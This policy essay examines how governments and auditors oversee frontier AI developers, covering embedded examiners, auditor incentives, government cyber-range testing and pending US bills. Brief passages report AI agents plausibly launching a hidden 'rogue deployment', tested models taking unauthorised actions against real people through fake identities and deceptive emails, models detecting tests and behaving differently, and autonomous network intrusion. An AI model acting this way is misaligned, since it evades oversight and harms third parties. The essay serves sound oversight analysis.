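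Inspectors follow up to check whether the company fixed the problem. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer publish which recommendations it accepts and then report its progress, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company in breach could delay certain releases or training runs until it complies in the most important areas. Inspectors should read the company's account of the fix and also repeat the original test. If they found the gap by sampling 60 alerts, they need a new random sample, because the company will already have corrected the alerts in the old one.

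Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A finding that a monitor works would expire when the company replaced the monitor or gave its agents a new way to reach the internet. Matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, could wait for the next full inspection.

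### Published reviews of real developers

No developer appears to have published an outside review of its compliance with its whole safety framework, although Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both promised to commission compliance reviews by 2025. Anthropic's own review, published in 2024, reported several shortfalls in its first year under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, including the late evaluations and the weak prompting. The company had also replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy, and its tests in one area were not designed to provide a safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk. The list is unusually candid, but the company itself chose what to look for and decided how serious each lapse was.

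METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is the most detailed published example of an outsider checking a developer's reasoning. The review covered one section, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately show this. METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field in months of public use.

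Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, who were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if everyone had chosen it, the true probability could have been anywhere from zero to just under 50%. Staff were also told, in the survey's title and introduction, that the company would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level.

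Five people initially gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and flagged the statement as a significant problem. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it dropped the criticism from an updated version of its review. An inspector who saw only the published summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

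The review was not fully independent, because the agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information and veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR says it wants future agreements to allow only redaction.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

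The companies had no right to approve that report, but each could redact information about itself, or leave the pilot without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these decisions. The report's conclusions may well be right, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. This matters because a company with something to hide would have had the most reason to leave.

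## Government examiners and hired auditors

METR could study four developers' internal agents only because the companies agreed. An inspector's findings depend partly on who chose the inspector, who pays, and who can end the visit. Governments can send officials on occasional visits, station them at a company for years, or rely on private auditors.

| | Visiting officials | Embedded examiners | Private auditors |
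|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Records and staff, for days or weeks | Daily contact, close to what an employee has | Whatever the contract or statute allows |
| Independence | Strong, since the company does not choose them and they leave before they make friends | The company does not choose them, but long contact can breed sympathy | Weak if the company hires them, stronger if an authority assigns and pays them |
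| Expertise | Broad, with little knowledge of any one company's systems | Deep knowledge of one company | The best available today, in a handful of organisations |
| Cost | Lowest | Highest, with full-time staff at every company | Falls on the company, but the regulator still has to check the auditors |

Visits are suited to checking things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release. An official can find that out in a week, and one who visits six developers a year can compare their answers. But visitors spend much of their time learning how the company works. METR and Redwood needed six days at OpenAI to investigate one incident, even though they already knew the field well. An official who returned a year later would find new models, new monitoring software and probably new staff.

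### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at nuclear power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It has normally kept at least two at each site. These resident inspectors walk through the plant, attend its daily meetings, watch maintenance and tests, and read the reports workers file when something goes wrong. Specialists from regional offices visit to cover subjects such as radiation protection, so the residents need not be experts in everything.

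NRC rules settle several practical points that an AI developer would probably dispute. The plant's owner must provide free office space and give resident inspectors the same access as regular employees. Staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The owner pays for the residents' time, but the money goes to the NRC, so the owner cannot choose a friendlier inspector. To keep residents independent, the NRC limits a posting to seven years, restricts their investments in nuclear companies and sends managers to observe their work.

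Resident inspectors can still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. NRC staff had known that rust and boric acid kept clogging air filters in the reactor building, but they had not traced the cause. They saw the evidence because they were there every day, but that probably also made them used to it.

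Bank supervisors work in larger teams. The Federal Reserve assigns a standing team to each of the largest US banks, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal regulator, has its own examiners at the biggest national banks. The teams read risk reports throughout the year, question executives and test particular controls. Supervisors also run "horizontal" reviews, in which they ask several banks the same questions at once, so that unusual answers are easier to spot. At the Fed, officials from outside the team review its conclusions, so a bank cannot get a good rating just by persuading the people it sees every week.

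Even large teams can be ineffective. The Comptroller had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. Senate investigators found that the bank had kept information from the examiners, and that the examiners had not followed up when the London office repeatedly broke the bank's own risk limits.

In 2009 the New York Fed commissioned David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its failings. He described supervisors who deferred to the banks and watered down their own findings, and one person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within three weeks. To guard against capture, the Comptroller's office normally moves the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years. Federal law also requires senior examiners to wait a year after leaving the government before working for the bank they examined.

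An agency loses knowledge when it rotates its examiners. Nuclear plants change slowly, so an inspector in the sixth year of a posting can still use what he or she learned in the first. Much of what an examiner knows about an AI developer's monitoring system could be obsolete within a year, so rotating examiners every two or three years would lose less knowledge than it would at a nuclear plant. The agency could stagger the postings so that someone on the team always remembers what the developer promised the year before.

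Limits on changing jobs are harder to copy. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint of the same name for a federal law, points out that a credible evaluator has to hire people from frontier developers because hardly anyone else has the expertise. A long ban on returning to industry would deter many of them. A one-year ban, plus a rule against examining a former employer, seems tolerable.

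No US law yet puts government examiners inside an AI developer, although the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would do so.

### ARI's three phases

ARI wants a standing federal team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's, to examine each developer's safety practices while other federal staff test its models. Private auditors would take over some compliance checks only when there were enough good auditors. If the law covered six developers, there would be 30 compliance examinations in each cycle, one per developer in each of ARI's five areas of risk.

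| Phase | Who examines each area at each developer | Government examinations | Private examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The government | 30 | None |
| Two | The government, and an accredited auditor chosen by the developer | 30 | 30 |
| Three | One accredited auditor chosen by the developer and another assigned by the government | A permanent minimum share | Most of the 60 |

Before any work in an area shifted to them, a designated official would have to certify, against fixed criteria, that the area had enough accredited auditors. Cyber testing might therefore reach the third phase while loss-of-control testing stayed in the first. ARI accepts that a healthy market of auditors may never appear, and its plan does not depend on one.

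ARI justifies using private auditors by arguing that the government will run short of capacity as developers and models multiply. The second phase would not ease that shortage, because the government would still do all 30 examinations and would also have to supervise the auditors. It would, however, let the regulator compare two examinations of the same area and look into any marked difference. An auditor found to have acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. These checks are a good reason not to hurry through the second phase.

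Developers would pay for private examinations through a fund that the regulator runs. ARI also wants auditors and government teams to rotate, with limits on people moving between jobs as examiners and jobs at developers. Auditors could have some protection from lawsuits while the government was examining the same area, but would lose it as the public came to rely on their work. Developers would get no immunity for passing an examination.

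ARI would also cap the share of an auditor's income that can come from one developer, and adjust the cap to the size of the market. With so few developers, the cap could not be very low. An auditor paid equally by six developers would get almost 17% of its income from each. If three auditors served two developers each, every auditor would get half its income from a single client.

Khan questions whether private auditors are necessary. US agencies use them to check cloud computing services because officials have too many services to assess themselves. There are only about five frontier developers, so officials could assess them directly, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest.

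Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also wants outsiders stationed permanently inside AI developers, but he would send private evaluators. He argues that they have skills the government lacks, and that safety staff already talk to them but would say less to officials. Private evaluators could also work for whichever department ends up in charge of AI. He considers placing government staff inside private companies too intrusive. He admits that developers could capture the evaluators, but expects the risk to fall once the government, rather than the developer, decides whether they get access.

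Leicht is right about where the expertise is today. His point about intrusion is less convincing, since a private evaluator who reads the same messages and reports to the White House intrudes about as much as an official would. He would prefer a statute but thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon enough, so he proposes that the White House tell developers to grant access. Until a law backed that request, evaluators would have reason to stay on good terms with the developers they evaluate. With about five companies to inspect, a small government team that hires private specialists for particular tests looks like the better starting point.

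### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
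2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, and the structure is sensible. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

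The original text had no dates, but the companies and the task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. Stan lists five commitments.

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, and whether it can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and who reads the results |
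| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How much detail to give |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | What counts as independent, and what happens if the committee does not meet |

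The last commitment is worded particularly tentatively. The White House said each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order. A company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards, so the auditor may start work with nothing to audit against. The company will also write those standards itself. Two companies could both truthfully announce that they had hired an external auditor by the December deadline, even if one hired an accounting firm to review paperwork for a week and the other gave experienced evaluators months of access to its internal models.

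The dates still have some value because journalists can ask six companies in January whom they hired and what the contract covers. The accord also anticipates that Congress or regulators may eventually turn its measures into law.

### State audit duties

Illinois went further with Senate Bill 315, which requires large developers to have yearly independent audits, though only to check compliance. OpenAI's blueprint would require something similar nationwide, with each large developer hiring a third party every year to audit its internal controls, governance and implementation of its framework.

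Khan objects that the developer would hire and pay its own auditor. The audit also would not check whether the developer's public reports were complete or redacted too much. She suggests that the developer file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator, which would be an easy improvement to any of the state laws.

California has started by regulating the auditors, through two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which the California State Assembly calls "super-auditors" because they can assess whether a system goes beyond minimum legal requirements. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls, processes or systems that a company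 needs to comply with state law.

OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing and a separate Californian regime could fragment them further. That concern is reasonable for rules on the content of audits, but less so for a list of who may perform them. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

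Newsom had also asked a group of experts whether the state should embed evaluators in the leading companies. In November his administration recommended mandatory independent oversight, with safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

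California's ASSURE Act, or Assembly Bill 1, would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). The bill, introduced on 7 December 2026, is not law. The state would assign the auditors to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). That spending test would cover well-funded laboratories that the current law's revenue test misses.

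*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which endorses the bill, notes that it would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. The state's attorney general is a co-sponsor, which is rare and should help the bill's chances.

If the state assigned private evaluators to developers, developers could not pick lenient ones, and embedding the evaluators in the company would give them time to learn its systems. Doing both is better than a yearly audit by a firm that the developer chose. However, the evaluators would then face the same pressures as bank examiners, so they would need similar rules on rotation and later employment.

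Congress could still block the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody has formally introduced it.

### Certification in return for legal protection

Illinois would punish a developer that refused an audit, whereas *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding developers that volunteer for certification. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misused their models, while developers that stayed out would face the ordinary risk of being sued.

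Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. AI changes quickly and nobody knows which rules work best, so he would let private bodies compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Because joining is optional, the system would also have to compete with ordinary liability law. A private body could also pass safety information between developers, who might violate antitrust law if they shared it directly. Ball limits the plan to software development. He tentatively thinks existing law can handle robots, drones and self-driving cars, so a drone maker would gain nothing from the plan.

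The main difficulty is that protection from lawsuits attracts developers most when it takes the most from people harmed by misuse. A developer will join if certification costs less than the lawsuits it expects to avoid, so few will join if courts rarely hold developers responsible for what customers do. If courts often do, many will join, but those people will lose claims they would otherwise have won. A legislature could reduce that loss by requiring certified developers to pay into a compensation fund, although that would make certification less attractive.

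Competition between certifiers can also lower standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they sold, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. Ball proposes safeguards against this, but the government would have to detect lax certifiers, which requires much of the expertise he doubts a government regulator would have.

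ARI rejects the exchange. Under its blueprint, a good examination result would not even create a presumption that a developer had been careful. That seems right while nobody knows how reliable these audits are. Courts could still reasonably treat certification as evidence of care, which would give developers some reason to seek it without blocking claims in advance.

### What happened to pollution auditors in Gujarat

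The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator and 473 plants, of which they randomly chose about half for the new system. It had four parts:

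- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the repeat measurements.

The remaining plants kept the old system, and their auditors' reports were mostly worthless. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants broke the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented them.

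Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a plant from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, since they were most at risk of regulatory action once the regulator had accurate readings.

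The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can determine the findings. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the separate effects of random assignment, the central fund and the repeat measurements are unknown.

Random assignment would be much less effective in a market of six developers. With three qualified auditors, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the same one again the next year, and each auditor could expect to audit the same developer again soon. An auditor might also go easy on a developer in the hope of other work, such as a contract to test the developer's next model. A regulator could ban such contracts, but auditors would have so few clients that the ban might drive them out of business.

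Central payment would work with any number of firms. It would not remove every financial tie, because access to an unreleased model is itself valuable. Researchers build reputations on what they learn from that access, and a developer could offer more of it to the evaluators it likes. A regulator should therefore set the terms of access as well as the fee.

Repeat checks should also work well for facts that a second auditor can verify, for example by recounting unreviewed alerts or rerunning a test on a saved copy of a model. If the regulator rechecks one in five findings at random, an auditor who falsifies five has a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8^5), and an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance. But two honest experts can read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model might escape its developer's control. If the regulator cut an auditor's pay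 for every such disagreement, auditors would learn to guess what the regulator wanted to hear.

The Gujarat auditors invented results, and nobody has shown that METR or its peers do the same. AI evaluators are more likely to soften a criticism or avoid a sensitive question so that a developer will invite them back, and rechecking the finished report would not reveal what they chose to leave out. An assigned auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to soften or omit anything.

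### Staff and money

All of these arrangements require officials who can tell a good examination from a bad one, and there are still very few such officials. New York's DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September 2026. Registered developers pay its costs, however, so its budget need not depend on how much the legislature is willing to spend. Its parent department examines banks and insurers and could lend it staff who know how to run an examination, though probably not many who understand AI training.

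The EU's AI Office is much larger, with more than 125 staff in 2025 according to the European Commission. But many of them work on research funding, policy and support for businesses. Only some supervise general-purpose models, and they have to cover companies around the world.

CAISI has technical experts but little money for an agency that might have to examine every American frontier developer. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. METR and Redwood spent roughly $400,000 on AI agents to read the evidence from a single incident. At that rate, 25 such investigations would have used up the full $10 million, leaving nothing for salaries. Leicht also describes CAISI as embattled within the Commerce Department and unlikely to have the administration's full trust.

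The draft Great American AI Act implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Khan. With that budget, she expects staffing to limit the centre more than computing, because it would be hiring against companies that pay far more. Special hiring rules could speed up recruitment but would not close the pay gap.

A rough estimate suggests that embedded examiners would be affordable on such a budget. ARI's fictional Unicorn AI has 10 to 12 examiners, so six companies would need 60 to 72. If each cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $30 million to $36 million a year. The $500,000 figure is well above ordinary federal pay, but a government that paid less would probably have to hire less experienced examiners or rely on private ones. CAISI's old budget would have covered 20 examiners, enough for two companies at most.

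Australia also plans a regulator. It already has an AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2025 with about A$30 million in funding. The institute tests models and advises existing regulators but cannot order a company to change anything. A new regulator could draw on the institute's staff, but it would also need lawyers, investigators, and access to developers, most of which are based in the United States.

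## Government tests and approval before release

A government laboratory can run its own tests on a model, while an inspector who reads a developer's logs sees only the tests the developer chose to run. The two best-known laboratories are CAISI, in the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both test models before public release, but neither can order a developer to withhold one.

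### How a laboratory tests a model

CAISI works under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In May 2026 CAISI extended the programme to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so it can now examine new versions of Grok. The British institute relies on similar cooperation. A developer that stopped sharing its models would lose goodwill with the US or British government, but it would not break any AI law.

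A typical test has five steps:

1. The developer gives the testers access to a model close to its final form. They usually send it instructions over a secure connection, while the weights stay on the developer's computers.
2. The developer also supplies a version with some or all of its safeguards switched off.
3. The testers give the model tasks, software tools, and a limit on time or money.
4. They score the results and compare them with those of earlier models or human experts.
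5. They send their findings to the developer and other parts of government, and sometimes publish a summary.

The second step matters because a refusal can hide an ability. If a model declines to plan a cyberattack, the testers still don't know whether it could have carried out the attack. A thief who copied the weights could train the model to stop refusing and find out whether it has that ability.

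Hacking ability is fairly easy to score, because the model either reaches a protected file or doesn't. Biology is harder, since no laboratory will let a model guide someone through making a real pathogen. Testers instead ask the model questions about laboratory work and have specialists grade the answers, or check whether novices do better on harmless tasks with the model than with a search engine.

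A score also needs a comparison. When the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, it solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best of the other models they tried. With a difference of only four challenges, o1 was probably somewhat better, but the test gave little evidence about whether it could break into a company.

Realistic tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026 the British institute gave two models internet access and turned off their main cyber safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other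 two. The institute is now building new network controls and live monitoring, which a government laboratory should arguably have had before testing began.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the British institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. It had built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, to find out whether a model could break into a well-defended organisation without human help.

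The AI Security Institute's earlier test networks were easier to attack than Zero Energy. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The designers had also left a weak path for the model to find in the earlier networks, but they left none in Zero Energy. They spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

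The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

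The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI says a model can reach it in two ways. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second, but a single simulated network cannot show that a model would succeed against many real ones.

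Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other limits of the test. No security team was watching the network, and a typical successful run lasted most of a day, so in a real company somebody might have noticed the intruder and cut it off. A setup error also gave the model a head start. The institute tested a version that members of the public cannot use, so the results do not show how well OpenAI's safeguards work. That would take a separate test, in which people try to get the public version to help with an attack.

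Even so, the head start probably does not fully explain 23 successes in 23 completed runs. The older model failed every time on the same network, so the task was not trivially easy. The attacks are also cheap enough that a criminal group with a comparable model without safeguards could afford to target hundreds of companies. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which a plant operator or aircraft manufacturer can do without knowing anything else about the model.

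The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model, with safeguards, about five days later, and the results became public on 1 December. If the institute had thought the safeguards too weak, it could have told OpenAI and the British government, but it could not have delayed the launch.

### What a pass cannot prove

GPT-6.2 Astra's success proves that it could break into that network. A failure would have been much weaker evidence that it could not. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking in on each attempt. The chance that it fails 12 times in a row is

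0.9^12 ≈ 28%,

so testers would record a clean result more than a quarter of the time. An attacker need not stop at 12. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. At $168 an attempt, all 50 would cost $8,400.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all 12 test runs fail | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | Almost 100% |
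| 10% | 28% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 54% | 92% |
| 1% | 89% | 39% |

Twelve failures and no successes would let the testers say with 95% confidence only that the success rate was below about 22%. They would need almost 300 failures without a success to lower that limit to 1%. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker uses the same tools as the testers. An attacker with better tools, or one who trained the model further, might succeed far more often. A laboratory can reduce this problem by giving the model more time, better software and more attempts, but it cannot try everything that millions of users will try in the following year.

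A test result, like an inspector's findings, goes out of date when the developer changes the system, and it covers only the dangers the testers thought to check for. Some models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

Tests can also become too easy. Two models have broken into the Zero Energy network in every completed run, so the institute can now use it to compare their successors only on speed and cost. It will need a harder network, and this one took five months to build. Zero Energy should still be useful for testing other companies' models, which the institute expects to do.

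A government that used tests to approve releases would have to decide how much doubt to accept. A laboratory can defend a finding that a model could not do the dangerous tasks it was tested on, but the judgement that the model is safe to release also depends on the developer's safeguards, its security and its plans for when something goes wrong.

### Holding back a release in the United States

No US statute requires developers to get federal approval before releasing a model. But developers now have a good deal of contact with the government before a major launch, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much choice they have.

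In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system of evaluation and early access, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government may classify the benchmarks used for that decision. At the White House on 4 August, officials presented a detailed framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it.

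The administration does not plan to publish the framework. Nolan pieced together its main terms from press reports and people familiar with it:

- It covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Neither of those conditions has a clear definition.
- Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible.
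- Officials from various parts of the administration review it, with no single agency in charge.
- The model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. The developer's own employees may have only limited use of it during the review.
- Chosen "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models, but the list is not public.

The name "voluntary" may understate the government's influence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post, goes further. It describes Washington "pulling the plug" on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in June, before a model returned in July with government involvement. The post is weak evidence for so serious a claim,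 and it does not make clear whether officials gave an order or the company agreed to a request.

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot by itself require a private company to submit a model or wait for an answer. The government can still influence these companies because it is a large customer, controls exports of advanced technology, and licenses SpaceX's rocket launches. Even without making threats, officials can probably obtain a delay of up to 30 days from a developer that wants to stay on good terms with them. Outsiders cannot tell how often officials have asked for longer delays or made a release conditional on changes to the model.

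Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which usually wants more regulation than R Street, also objects, arguing that the rules cannot protect the public if only the companies know them. Smaller laboratories worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models over their own. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, argues that a civilian agency should do the work, where people can see and question it.

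Comparing the current system with licensing may make it look better than it is. An applicant for a launch licence can read the criteria, knows who decides, and can challenge a refusal, whereas a developer whom officials quietly ask to wait has no formal decision to challenge. Rivals cannot tell whether officials treated both companies alike, and the public cannot tell whether officials examined a model at all.

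The administration's case must be inferred largely from the system's design. Publishing the benchmarks could reveal to foreign governments which abilities the NSA worries about most, and developers could train their models to do well on them. Early access gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. A voluntary framework was also ready within two months, while Congress has yet to pass a law. Zero Energy strengthens the argument about time, because the best models went from a small, weak network to a hardened one in about seven months.

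These are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but not to hide which kinds of model the framework covers, how long a review can last, who makes the decision or how a company can object. Officials could publish all of that without revealing any of the tests.

The framework also has two gaps that publishing it would not fix. It apparently leaves out open-weight models, including the ones that worry officials most, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Companies also submit models shortly before launch, when staff may already have used them for months. A review just before launch would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model.

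### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would write federal oversight of these models into law. According to Hashim and colleagues, under all three a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. The bills differ on who does the testing and whether a developer has to wait for permission to release a model.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first of the three proposals, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026, with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since produced a revised version without him. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, the date of the press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act,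 a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verifiers, which the government licenses and the developer hires | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
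| What triggers a test | Ongoing assessment, with a report at least every six months and extra ones on demand | A planned release | A planned deployment, internal or external |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| Internal use | Covered | The approval rule applies to release | Covered before it starts |
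| When duties begin | Most about a year after enactment, but private verification later | Hashim and colleagues give no date | Emergency powers almost at once, most other duties after 18 months |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not require approval before release. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they released the model. Large developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department, using a form almost identical to New York's, and hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks.

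The adequacy check would apply only to "very large" developers, meaning those that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Affiliates count towards both figures, as they do towards California's revenue test. Each developer would hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework, management and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would send its report to the government and the company at the same time. That last rule is sensible because the company could not ask for changes before officials had the findings.

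After the report, the company would have 14 days to submit a plan to fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. The department could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or a major change to a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

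Under this unusual standard, a company's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier estimates that a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost $20 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, so on a simple reading the model would be acceptable if its expected benefits were worth $300 million. But the benefits might go mostly to the developer and its customers, while other people bore the risk. The estimates would also be very uncertain, and the company would have a strong incentive to overstate the benefits.

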